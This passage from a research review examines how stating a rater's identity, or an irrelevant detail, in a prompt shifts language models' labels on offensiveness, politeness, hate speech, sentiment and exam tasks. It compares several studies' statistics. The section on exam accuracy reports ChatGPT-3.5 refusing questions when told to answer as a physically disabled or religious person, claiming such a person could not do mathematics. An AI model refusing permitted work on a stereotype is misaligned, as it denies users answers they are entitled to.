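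GPT-4o's offensiveness shifts have a wider range for identities only because of the 0.29 shift for non-binary people. Without that group, the range would be 0.16 to 0.24. The 0.29 shift is based on 124 ratings and is nearly three standard errors above GPT-4o's average, but one of the placebos produced an equally unusual result. When the prompt gave the zodiac sign as Cancer, Claude's offensiveness ratings shifted by 0.27, against a placebo average of 0.21. With 383 ratings, that is also nearly three standard errors above average. Cancer also produced GPT-4o's largest placebo shift on offensiveness. Perhaps the models react to the name of the disease, but among 44 placebo details a few should stand out by chance. The shift for non-binary people could reflect a real effect, but the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for an effect of the Cancer zodiac sign.

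Like the main measure, this test doesn't distinguish upward shifts from downward ones. If a model raised its ratings by 0.25 for one group and lowered them by 0.25 for another, the two groups would have identical absolute shifts. Similar absolute shifts across identities therefore don't show that the model gives the same ratings whichever identity is stated.

### Random variation between runs

Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment once, citing limited funds (the GPT-4o answers cost $54 and the Claude answers $60). They used the companies' default settings, under which the models' answers are partly random, so a model could change its rating if it received the same prompt again. Neither the identity shift nor the placebo shift measures how often this would happen.

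Random rises and falls in a model's ratings tend to cancel in a signed average, but each one adds to an absolute average. If 10% of the ratings changed by one step when the same prompt was repeated, the absolute shift would be 0.10. This background level could differ between tasks, for example if a larger share of the emails than of the comments falls on the border between two labels.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a model's answers can vary by chance. It gave a small model survey questions and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. At temperature 0, the model always picks the likeliest answer. At temperature 1, its answer differed from that one 5.9% of the time when it simulated people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Two runs at temperature 1 would then disagree on about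 11% of answers. The model was trained on survey data and is much smaller than GPT-4o or Claude, so the figure may not apply to them. But if each disagreement were one step on the rating scale, a similar rate would account for roughly half of the shifts in Schäfer and colleagues' tables.

Researchers can measure this directly by including both a repeat and a placebo. In *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), a simulated population answered a question about trust in institutions twice. Some of the simulated people saw nothing new between the two answers, and others saw an irrelevant text. The average change differed by less than 0.06 points between these conditions at each of three temperatures. These averages are signed, so they show that the placebo didn't push answers in one direction, but not how many answers changed. A researcher comparing politeness and offensiveness would want both the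 average change and the number of changed answers for each task.

Occhipinti and colleagues use probabilities as ratings, so their ratings involve no random sampling, and their instruction-tuned models do not shift more on politeness than on offensiveness. It is too late to run the missing repeat for Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's own service, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists 22 October 2025 as the retirement date for the version that Schäfer and colleagues used. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but did not withdraw it from the API at that time.

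### Different labels and missing context

The models also used a slightly different scale from the human raters. The human scale ends at "very", which is the fourth label in the models' list, below "extremely". If a person and a model both rated an email "very polite", their scores would therefore differ by one point.

This can't create a shift by itself, because the model chooses from the same labels with and without an identity, but it could affect the size of a shift. A model that moves from "very polite" to "extremely polite" shifts by a full step, whereas a person might give a 5 in both cases. Human raters placed the emails higher on the scale than the comments, so if the models did too, this would inflate the politeness shift more than the offensiveness shift. The texts' position on the scale may also matter for other reasons, such as how far a rating can move.

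The prompts also leave out the setting that Pei and Jurgens gave their raters and mention only "the following text". A blunt request may be acceptable from a colleague but not from a stranger, and the prompts don't specify who is writing to whom. A stated age or occupation might imply a setting. For instance, describing the rater as retired might suggest that the text is not a work email. Some of the politeness shift could therefore come from a difference in the implied setting, and testing prompts that name the setting would show how much.

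## On which other subjective tasks does a stated identity change a model's labels?

Stating an identity changes models' labels for toxicity (how hostile a comment is), hate speech, sentiment (how positive or negative a text is) and stance (whether its author supports something). The most affected task varies between studies. Sentiment was the most affected in one comparison but less affected than hate speech in another. The model, the number of labels and the prompt's wording often matter at least as much as the task.

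### Label changes in seven datasets

Beck and colleagues made the broadest early comparison, using 17 models that are now long out of date. They took 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. For each text, they gave each model five identities, stating gender, race, age, education and political affiliation either together or one at a time. They took the majority label across the five identities and counted how often it differed from the default label.

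The table averages their published results over the 17 models. For each model and dataset, they report only the version of the prompt that changed the most labels, so the figures are higher than an average over all versions would be.

| Dataset | Task | Number of labels | Labels changed | Changed, as a share of random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaz | Sentiment | 5 | 40% | 49% |
| DP | Toxicity | 5 | 35% | 44% |
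| H-Twitter | Hate speech | 4 | 31% | 41% |
| SE2016 | Stance | 3 | 27% | 40% |
| GWSD | Stance | 3 | 26% | 39% |
| GHC | Hate speech | 2 | 21% | 43% |
| Jigsaw | Toxicity | 2 | 21% | 41% |

Beck and colleagues conclude that identities affect labels most on the Diaz and DP datasets and less on hate speech. But the order of the datasets in the table also matches their order by number of labels. A change from "very toxic" to "extremely toxic" is a change of label on DP, while on Jigsaw both answers would count as "yes".

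The last column makes a rough correction for this. If a model picked among k labels at random, two of its answers to the same text would differ with probability

1 − 1/k,

which is 50% for two labels and 80% for five. Dividing by this figure leaves six of the seven datasets between 39% and 44%, with sentiment slightly higher. The correction is crude, because models don't use all labels equally often, but it shows that the number of labels could account for most of the ranking.

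The two toxicity datasets also differ from each other by 14 percentage points, which is more than most tasks differ from one another. In a regression on individual texts, model family and size predicted label changes, but the task was not a significant predictor (p = 0.44). With only seven datasets across four tasks, this test could have missed moderate differences. Beck and colleagues also looked for texts whose label changed in every model and found none.

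The largest changes in labels came from models that could barely do the tasks. The smallest version of Dolly-V2 changed 84% of its toxicity labels and 90% of its sentiment labels when the prompt stated an identity. On sentiment, it matched individual raters' labels 7% of the time without an identity and 15% with one. Random guessing would have matched them 20% of the time.

InstructGPT and the larger OPT-IML, the two models that performed best overall, changed far fewer labels. On average, they changed 33% of their sentiment labels and 8% of their hate speech labels. That gap is too large for the number of labels to explain, so the difference between the sentiment dataset and the hate speech datasets is real for at least these two models.

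Even this difference may not come from the task alone, because the identities differed too. Beck and colleagues had the real raters' profiles only for DP and Diaz, and reused the DP profiles for the other five datasets. About half of the DP raters are under 35, but Occhipinti and colleagues note that the Diaz study recruited only people over 50. The models therefore used older people's profiles when rating sentiment and those of a mostly younger group for every other task.

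The most influential attribute also varied with the task. Stating race alone changed the most labels in 12 of 34 combinations of model and dataset for the two hate speech datasets, but in only 8 of 85 for the other five datasets. Perhaps the word "race" makes a model more sensitive to racism in the text, whichever race the prompt names, but nobody has tested this.

### Changes from rewording alone

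Labels can also change after an irrelevant edit, as they did with the placebo prompts for politeness and offensiveness. Beck and colleagues checked this for the two best models by paraphrasing the instruction, for example to begin with "Imagine you are". They also paraphrased the plain prompt, which names no identity, so their results show how many labels change from paraphrasing alone.

| Dataset | InstructGPT, identity added | InstructGPT, plain prompt reworded | OPT-IML, identity added | OPT-IML, plain prompt reworded |
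|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Diaz | 37% | 16% | 29% | 24% |
| Toxicity, DP | 17% | 19% | 13% | 13% |
| Stance, GWSD | 17% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| Stance, SE2016 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw | 8% | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Hate speech, H-Twitter | 8% | 3% | 10% | 11% |
| Hate speech, GHC | 6% | 2% | 9% | 6% |
| **Average** | **15%** | **9%** | **14%** | **13%** |

For OPT-IML, rewording the plain prompt changed almost as many labels as adding an identity. InstructGPT responded more to identities, except on DP and SE2016. Paraphrasing changed the most labels, 35%, when OPT-IML labelled sentiment with an identity in the prompt. Removing the instruction, so that the prompt contained only the identity, the text and the list of labels, changed up to 95% of OPT-IML's labels on H-Twitter.

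The datasets also rank similarly in both kinds of column. Sentiment and DP are at or near the top whether the edit adds an identity or only rewords the question, and GHC is always at or near the bottom. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect how easily each dataset's labels change in general.

The way a prompt states an identity matters too. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine ways of doing so, which combine three formats with three kinds of cue:

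| Format | Cue |
|---|---|
| Direct: "You are a Hispanic woman" | Explicit: "a Hispanic woman" |
| Third person: "Think of a Hispanic woman" | Structured: "a person of gender 'female'" |
| Interview: a question about identity and the person's answer | Name: "Ms. Hernandez" |

The experiments covered five open models and up to 15 combinations of race and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios and answered survey questions, so the results don't rank labelling tasks, but they show how much a prompt's wording can change the output. When the prompt told Google's Gemma 3 to think of a Hispanic person, 70% of its self-descriptions were not in English, compared with none when the prompt gave the same identity in an interview format.

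Interviews and names also led models to use fewer words that set a group apart from White people or men, such as "heritage" and "resilience". Wording made less difference on the survey questions. When an interview gave the identity with explicit or structured cues, the best model's answers were an average distance of 0.12 from that group's answers. The distance was 0.14 for interviews with names and for the other two formats. Random answers score 0.25.

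### Disagreement between identities on hate speech and sentiment

Beck and colleagues' majority vote hides differences between the five identities. If two identities lead to a harsher label and three leave it unchanged, the vote shows no change. Two studies from 2026 measure these differences directly, as the agreement between the labels a model gives the same texts under different identities. Low agreement means that the labels depend heavily on the identity in the prompt.

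In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, using 21 single-attribute identities. The models also judged the sentiment of 263 sentences from film reviews, using 12 identities that combine age, gender and race. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between identities.

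| | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral Medium | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, identities differing in age | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Hate speech, identities differing in gender | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech, identities differing in race | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Hate speech, identities differing in political view | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| **Film reviews, identities differing in age, gender and race** | **0.96** | **0.98** | **0.84** |

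All three models' labels depended more on the identity for hate speech than for sentiment, whereas Beck and colleagues found the opposite. The film review identities differ in up to three ways, so one might expect labels to vary more between them. Yang and colleagues also left out posts that the three human raters had each labelled differently, which probably removed some of the posts where an identity would matter most.

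The reversal most likely occurs because the two sentiment datasets are very different. Most of the film-review sentences are clearly favourable or unfavourable. The Diaz dataset has five labels, of which "neutral" is the most common, and its human raters agree only slightly more than they would by chance. A researcher therefore can't give sentiment a fixed place in a ranking of tasks, or infer from one sentiment dataset how much stated identities will change a model's labels on another.

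One post in the hate speech task expresses amazement that white South Africans look corporate even in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS labelled it hate speech when answering as a person with higher education, offensive when answering as a left-wing person or someone without formal education, and normal when answering as a right-wing person.

Agreement between identities doesn't reveal a shift that all the identities share. Mistral's labels agree well across stated religions (0.83), but stating a religion still moved them away from the labels it gave without an identity. On the three-step scale, its labels were on average 0.72 steps from the human label without an identity and 0.55 steps away as an atheist. Since the average error fell by 0.17 steps, the labels must have moved by at least that much on average.

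Yang and colleagues ran every prompt three times at the companies' default settings, but they don't report how consistent each model's labels were across runs. Some of the disagreement between identities could therefore be random, particularly for Qwen. But randomness is unlikely to explain why Mistral's agreement is much lower for political views than for any other attribute.

### The same task in different models

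The second study covers only hate speech, but it shows how much results can vary within one task. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) uses comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that people had labelled as hate or not hate, leaving out the "unsure" labels. Three open models labelled each comment in the role of members of two contrasting groups, such as men and women. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of labels and can be read like alpha. The human column compares the majority labels of the two groups.

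| Pair of identities | Human groups | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

When Llama is told to label as a Christian and then as an atheist, its two sets of labels agree no better than chance, while Nemo's agree about as well as those of real Christians and atheists. Across the table, agreement ranges from 0.00 to 0.88. In Yang and colleagues' study, the gap between hate speech and film reviews is at most 0.23 for identities that differ in age, gender or race. The choice of model can therefore matter far more than the choice between these two tasks.

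Kappa can be exactly zero because the model gives every comment the same label under one identity, so a zero doesn't have to mean that the two identities produce opposing judgments. Llama's labels as a Christian also have almost no relation to the overall human majority (kappa 0.003), which would fit this explanation.

Some of the comparisons also rely on few comments. The political pair shares only 96 and the sexuality pair 102, so those kappas could easily be off by 0.1 or more. Piot and Parapar recalculated the kappas on random halves of the comments and got nearly the same averages. But averages over many random halves will always be close to the full result, so this check doesn't show how much the kappas would change with a new set of comments.

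Piot and Parapar also told the model that it was a man and asked whether women would consider the comment hate speech, and the reverse. For Llama, this question raised agreement between the two sets of labels from 0.26 to 0.86 for gender and from 0.00 to 0.73 for religion. Part of the increase may occur because both prompts now mention both groups. Still, the effect of identity can seem very strong or fairly weak for the same model, comments and pair of groups, depending on the question.

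Identities that aren't demographic can also change a model's labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) describes how a model's hate speech labels vary when the prompt assigns it different Myers-Briggs personality types.

### Rankings on a common scale

Comparing tasks fairly requires the same models, identities, prompts and number of labels for each task. Occhipinti and colleagues come closest, because their three tasks, rating offensiveness, politeness and intimacy (how personal a Twitter post is), all use five-point scales. The table shows their average shifts for instruction-tuned models, converted to points on that scale.

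| Identity in the prompt | Offensiveness | Politeness | Intimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.07 |
| Black | +0.32 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Asian | +0.04 | +0.12 | 0.00 |
| Man | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Woman | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| **Average size, ignoring direction** | **0.13** | **0.09** | **0.05** |

Intimacy ratings shift least on average, but the order of the tasks depends on the identity. Stating that the rater is Black shifts offensiveness ratings most and politeness ratings hardly at all, while stating that the rater is White shifts politeness ratings most. For base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, the average shifts are nearly equal, at 0.14 for offensiveness and politeness and 0.15 for intimacy. All of these shifts are signed averages, so rises and falls cancel out.

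There is less evidence for other tasks. Only Beck and colleagues compare stance detection with the rest, and it may rank in the middle simply because it has three labels. Kamruzzaman and colleagues did not measure how many labels changed, but some of their results imply a minimum. For example, Mistral 7B's accuracy at naming the emotion in a text rose by 12.9 percentage points with its best identity prompt, so at least 12.9% of its labels must have changed.

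These studies show no consistent ranking of tasks by how much a stated identity changes the labels. Large differences between models appear repeatedly, but the models that respond most are not always from the same family. In Yang and colleagues' study, Qwen was the model whose hate speech labels depended most on the stated identity. In Piot and Parapar's study, a smaller Qwen model had the lowest agreement for gender, race and sexuality, but Llama had the lowest for religion and political views.

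The evidence on which attributes matter most is also mixed. Political views produced the lowest agreement on hate speech for all three models that Yang and colleagues tested, tied with education for Qwen. In Piot and Parapar's study, political views produced the lowest agreement only for Nemo, and Qwen's labels agreed more for the political pair than for any other.

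## Does identity also change labels that seem to have a right answer?

Labels that seem to have a right answer also vary with identity, for both people and models. In POPQUORN's reading comprehension task, scores varied with the raters' race, age and education. Many models also answer exam questions less accurately when the prompt states an identity, and some do so when it states only a name or a favourite colour. But when a question has a right answer, a gap between human groups may come from unequal knowledge or mistakes rather than different valid views.

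### Reading comprehension in POPQUORN

Besides collecting ratings, Pei and Jurgens had 459 people answer questions about short passages by highlighting the answer in the text. Each person answered about ten. The 1,000 questions come from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading comprehension test, and 305 of them have no answer in the passage.

The score, F1, measures how far the highlighted words overlap with the official answer. Precision is the share of the highlighted words that belong to the official answer, recall is the share of the official answer that the rater highlighted, and

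F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the official answer is "1066" and a rater highlights "in October 1066", recall is 1, precision is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. The table shows the main gaps from a mixed-effects regression like the ones for offensiveness and politeness. Asterisks mark statistically significant gaps.

| Group | Reference group | Gap in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.03* |
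| Black | Asian | −0.09* |
| Hispanic or Latino | Asian | −0.15* |
| White | Asian | −0.06* |
| Aged 40–44 | Aged 18–24 | +0.07* |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–24 | +0.12* |
| Over 65 | Aged 18–24 | +0.01 |
| College degree | High school | +0.03 |
| Graduate degree | High school | +0.06* |

Pei and Jurgens link the racial gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity in the United States, and they link the higher scores of middle-aged people and graduates to years of reading practice. They note that their survey can't test these explanations. The regression already controls for education level, so unequal schooling would have to affect the scores in some other way, such as through school quality.

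The gaps are also less certain than the asterisks suggest, because this regression again treats all the answers from one person as independent. If individuals differ as much here as they do when rating offensiveness (ρ = 0.24), correcting for this with ten answers per person would make the standard errors about 1.8 times as large. Only the gaps for Hispanic raters and for people aged 50 to 54 would remain significant.

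Some of the lost points may have little to do with comprehension. Pei and Jurgens looked at a sample of the errors and found that most people had located the right answer but highlighted too many words. A group that tends to highlight whole phrases would score lower than a group that highlights single words, even if both understood the passage equally well.

The official answers are not fully reliable either. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 cases in which the raters' answer did not completely match the official one. They report that the official answer was correct in only 12, the raters were right and the official answer was wrong in 8, and both were wrong in 2. This leaves 28 cases unexplained. Possibly both answers were acceptable in those 28, and the 12 are the cases in which only the official answer was right. At least 10 of the 50 official answers were wrong, but the error rate across all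 1,000 questions is probably much lower because these were disputed cases.

### Disagreement about inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested researchers' long-held assumption that each pair of sentences has one correct label. According to *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), they asked people to rate on a scale how strongly one sentence implies the other, using pairs from five popular datasets, and found persistent disagreement on particular pairs even though the datasets reported high agreement overall. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) adds that the disagreement remained with more raters and was not just noise around a single true label.

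*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) gives an example pair of sentences. In the first, most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable. In the second, he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Raters could choose more than one label, and their choices were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction. The label depends largely on whether agreeing with someone makes you a follower, which is unclear from the text.

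Such an even split is not typical of the task. The largest collection of this kind, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each pair, but its creators picked pairs on which only three of the original five raters had agreed. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls the source of the variation an open question. Persistent disagreement shows that individuals read a sentence differently, but not that these differences are related to gender or age.

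### Rater gender in four tasks

Biester, Sharma and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, tested whether gender explains any of this disagreement. They compared men's and women's labels on four tasks, ranging from identifying the emotions in a headline to inference. In their inference dataset, people judge from −3 to 3 how certain a writer is that something is true. For example, given the sentence "Did Tom notice that the shop had closed?", they judge how certain the writer is that the shop had closed.

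| Task | Men | Women | Items | Labels per item | Significant difference in how men and women used the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 6.0 | No |
| Similarity of two words | 196 | 157 | 498 | 38.7 | No |
| Sentiment | 736 | 744 | 14,071 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Inference | 282 | 211 | 1,200 | 9.3 | No |

They used a permutation test, which shuffles the raters into two random groups thousands of times and counts how often those groups differ by more than the men and women did. Because it shuffles people rather than individual labels, it avoids treating one person's many labels as independent evidence.

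Men and women used the labels differently only for sentiment, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did. Biester and colleagues also checked whether annotators agreed more with their own gender than with the other, and found no significant difference on any task. This check matters because men and women could use each label equally often and still disagree about which items it fits.

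The null result for headlines is weak evidence that gender has no effect. Six people can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the largest possible difference between the men and the women would occur by chance one time in ten. The inference result is more informative because it comes from nearly 500 raters. If gender affects these judgments, the effect is probably small. Biester and colleagues warn against extending their result to other demographic groups or other tasks.

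### Named entities and the sources of disagreement

Labelling named entities means marking the names in a text and saying whether each is a person, a place, an organisation or something else. In *Different Tastes of Entities*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) classified the reason for each disagreement between two sets of labels for the same text. For English and Danish they compared successive versions of established datasets, and for Bavarian they compared labels from two people working independently.

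| Reason for the disagreement | English (200 cases) | Danish (118) | Bavarian (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is ambiguous | 10% | 6% | 16% |
| The guidelines differ | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| A rater made an error | 11% | 42% | 67% |

Most of the English disagreements arose because the rules had changed. For instance, one version labels a national sports team as a place and a later one labels it as an organisation, so neither label is evidence about the person who applied it. A task can therefore have a right answer simply because someone wrote a rule. The survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* describes this as prescriptive annotation, in which the guidelines fix the answer and discourage raters from using their own judgment, whereas descriptive annotation encourages them to use it.

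Peng and colleagues divide errors into slips of attention and missing knowledge, as when a rater doesn't recognise Feucht as a small town in Bavaria. They found it hard to distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity. Two assessors who classified the reasons in 50 English cases agreed with a kappa of only 0.62, and they struggled most to decide whether the text lacked context or the rater lacked background knowledge. The researchers did not record whether some demographic groups make more errors than others.

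### Valid readings, missing knowledge and slips

One of the names that Peng and colleagues gave to students was William Hill, which can mean a businessman or the betting company he founded. Suppose that younger and older raters label this name differently. There are three possible reasons:

- **A valid reading.** The sentence fits both the man and the company, and the two groups find different interpretations natural.
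- **Missing knowledge.** The sentence clearly refers to the company, but fewer people in one group have heard of it.
- **A slip.** Both groups know the company, but one group works faster and clicks the wrong option more often.

Missing knowledge, a slip, and a different but valid reading can all produce the same gap in the data. A researcher could tell them apart by showing raters the missing fact and asking again. Raters who lacked the knowledge would change their answers, those who slipped would correct theirs on a second look, and those with a valid reading would keep theirs.

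The perspectivist argument for keeping differing labels applies only when those labels reflect valid readings. If 40% of raters call the company a person because they have never heard of it, a dataset that keeps both labels would teach a model that the company is partly a person. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* makes this point about its own labels for sentences such as "she started the book", which leave out an action like reading. Its raters disagreed because they had trouble imagining other scenarios, and usually only one label was correct, so the disagreement was not worth preserving.

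The majority can still be wrong. If only two out of ten raters know that Feucht is a town, a majority vote could discard the only correct labels. Counting both labels as valid would leave the wrong one in the data, so the remedy is to look up the name or find people who know the area. Wrong answers can be useful for other purposes. For example, a hospital testing a leaflet needs to know which patients will misread it, so it would want to record their answers exactly as given.

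Most questions in POPQUORN's reading task ask for a fact stated in the passage, so the gaps probably reflect missing knowledge, careless mistakes and different highlighting habits more than valid differences in interpretation. The published analysis can't separate these causes.

### Cultural cues on science questions

A language model that answers a science question correctly has the relevant knowledge whether or not the prompt mentions a nationality. Mukherjee and colleagues, whose experiment with cultural and irrelevant cues inspired the placebo prompts, therefore set a simple standard for culturally neutral questions. For every cue,

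answer with the cue = answer without the cue = correct answer.

They used 50 questions from each of four datasets, which covered etiquette, science, inference between sentences with a cultural background, and everyday morality. The morality questions were supposed to be as neutral as the science ones. The researchers combined each question with 30 examples of each of nine kinds of cue, in five wordings, for a total of 270,000 answers per model.

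On the science questions, naming a country changed at least 7 of Llama 3's 50 answers, and some cues changed as many as 15. The changes showed no cultural pattern. Naming India changed 7 answers, while biryani, the dish chosen to represent India, changed 14. If the model were drawing on an idea of Indian culture, both cues should have had similar effects. Llama's science answers changed most with a kind of cue that Mukherjee and colleagues had included as a placebo, a disease the person suffers from.

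A few of the changes may come from errors in extracting the answers. Llama and Mistral wrote long replies, and GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted the final choice from each. In a manual check of 50 replies, the extracted answer was wrong in 3.

The replies also show that an irrelevant detail can distort a model's answers. One question asked whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When told to answer as someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama judged the grammar of the sentence and called it acceptable, but as someone learning Java, it judged the act morally and called it unacceptable. Asked where migrants to the United States have mainly come from since 1980, Llama and Mistral picked answers that suited the country in the prompt.

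Some of these changes could be reasonable. In the published version of their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues add that a fair number of items in the supposedly neutral datasets depend on culture. GPT-4's answers changed most often on moral dilemmas that different cultures could resolve differently.

### Exam accuracy under assigned identities

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects with demographic identities. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 questions from 24 datasets, including law, chemistry, programming and ethics, and assigned it 19 identities one at a time. For comparison, they told it to answer as "a human", which gave about the same accuracy as stating no identity.

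The model lost over 35% of its accuracy on average when it answered as a physically disabled person. These drops are relative, so a fall from 60% correct to 39% counts as 35%. It lost about as much overall when it answered as a religious person, and 69% on college chemistry. Its overall accuracy did not fall significantly when it answered as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person.

Many of the errors were refusals. Some responses claimed that, as a physically disabled person, the model could not do mathematics, although it rejected that stereotype when asked directly. Refusals made up 58% of its errors as a physically disabled person and 49% as a religious person, but less than 11% for identities based on race, gender or politics. When Gupta and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered under both identities, large gaps in accuracy remained. On college mathematics, for example,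 it was 39% less accurate as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. However, that dataset has only 99 questions, and this comparison used a single run.

Gupta and colleagues' finding that 80% of the identities showed bias is weaker than it sounds, because an identity counts if accuracy falls significantly on at least one of the 24 datasets. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a false drop, and the comparisons are independent, an identity with no effect would meet this standard 46% of the time. But chance can't explain the results for physically disabled, religious and atheist people, each of whom had significant drops in accuracy on at least 20 of the 24 datasets.

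The prompts may have encouraged the drops. One of the three instructions said that the model's responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the person, and the other two required strict faithfulness to the identity. A model that follows such an instruction and has learned a stereotype about disabled people will give worse answers. The size of the drop also depended on the instruction. The average drop for a physically disabled person was 53% with one instruction and 40% across all three.

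Telling the model not to refuse, or not to rely on stereotypes, made little difference. Adding a relevant profession, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, reduced the gap considerably. This suggests that the model was predicting what the person would know, and that the profession replaced a stereotype with better information.

The effect varied between models. Llama 2 was significantly less accurate than its "human" baseline under 10 of 12 identities, while GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy differed significantly under 5 of 12, and by much less. The newer November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 lost more accuracy than the June version. All these models are now several generations old.

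### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, asked which effects a description of a person *should* have on questions with a verifiable answer. They propose three standards:

| Description in the prompt | Desired effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| An expert in the subject | No lower than without a description |
| An irrelevant detail, such as a name or favourite colour | No change |
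| A relevant trait, such as level of education | Accuracy rises with the level |

The study tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total, covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

Experts mostly met the standard, with accuracy staying level or improving on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant details did not meet it, because they changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks. The change was usually for the worse, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Schäfer and colleagues' placebos had a similar effect on ratings of offensiveness and politeness, but here a changed answer can be marked as wrong.

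These percentages need caution because each one depends on the worst result among twelve names or six colours. On the same assumptions as before, even if names and colours had no effect, the worst result would look significantly bad on 26% of tasks for names and 14% for colours. The lowest figure that Luz de Araujo and colleagues report is therefore no higher than chance would produce, but the highest is well above it. Their regression, which uses every name and colour, also shows a significant drop on average.

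Larger models were no more robust to irrelevant details. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore such details. They also had the models answer without a description, then revise the answer in character. Both methods helped only the models with 70 billion parameters or more. Revising also made the models less responsive to traits that should matter, such as education.

Education had a small effect. Averaged over all models, each of the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. Only the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order on most tasks.

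### What would a correct response be?

The three studies of models disagree about whether identity should change these answers. Mukherjee and colleagues want a model's answers to neutral questions to stay the same whatever identity it is given. Gupta and colleagues see no justification for lower scores under any of the identities they tested, even though their prompts ask the model to adopt the person's abilities. Luz de Araujo and colleagues expect a less educated person to do worse. Specifying what the model's answer is for resolves most of this disagreement.

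Suppose that 80% of graduates and 70% of people without degrees answer a certain question correctly. A user who wants the right answer should get it whatever identity the prompt states. A user who wants the single most likely answer from a person without a degree should also get the right answer, because most such people know it. The identity should only make a difference if the user wants a realistic spread of answers. In that case, about 20 of 100 simulated graduates and about 30 of 100 simulated people without degrees should get the question wrong.

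Such a simulation has to reproduce people's specific mistakes as well as their error rate. People without degrees find some questions much harder than others, and they tend to choose particular wrong answers. If they get 30% of questions wrong, a model that gets a random 30% wrong would have the right average accuracy but would be useless for finding out which sentence in a leaflet confuses people.

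A stated identity should rarely change the answer to a factual question when the goal is a single label. If the goal is to simulate a population, the model's answers should differ between groups by as much as real people's answers do, and that difference has to be measured. None of the three studies measured it. They scored the models against official answers, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues assumed the order they expected for education levels instead of basing it on data from people.

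In POPQUORN, graduates scored 6 points higher on reading comprehension, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people with only a high school education. The same difference in education raised the accuracy of Luz de Araujo and colleagues' models by about 1.4 points. The tasks and scores differ too much for an exact comparison, but these models may respond too little to education, while ChatGPT-3.5 responded far too much to physical disability. POPQUORN's question answering data record each rater's background, so they could be used to test directly whether a model given that background makes the same mistakes as the rater.

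## Whose ratings does a model match before and after an identity is stated?

Without a stated identity, models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness tend to match those of White raters a little better than those of Black raters. Stating the rater's identity does not reliably improve the match, and sometimes worsens it. Whether it helps depends largely on whether the model's original ratings were too high or too low for all groups, which has little to do with the group named in the prompt.

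### Black and White raters

Exam questions have official answers, but politeness ratings don't, so researchers compare a model's ratings with those of real people. Schäfer and colleagues took every human rating in their POPQUORN sample and measured its distance from the default rating of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

distance = |default rating − human rating|.

They then used a mixed-effects regression, with baselines for raters as well as texts, to find whose ratings were furthest from a model's. Sun and colleagues asked the same question about nine models, but compared each default rating with the group's average rating of the text. The table shows how much further the models' ratings were from Black raters' than from White raters', in points on the five-point scale.

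| | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Schäfer and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Schäfer and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Average of nine models (Sun and colleagues) | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Range of nine models (Sun and colleagues) | −0.07 to 0.32 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

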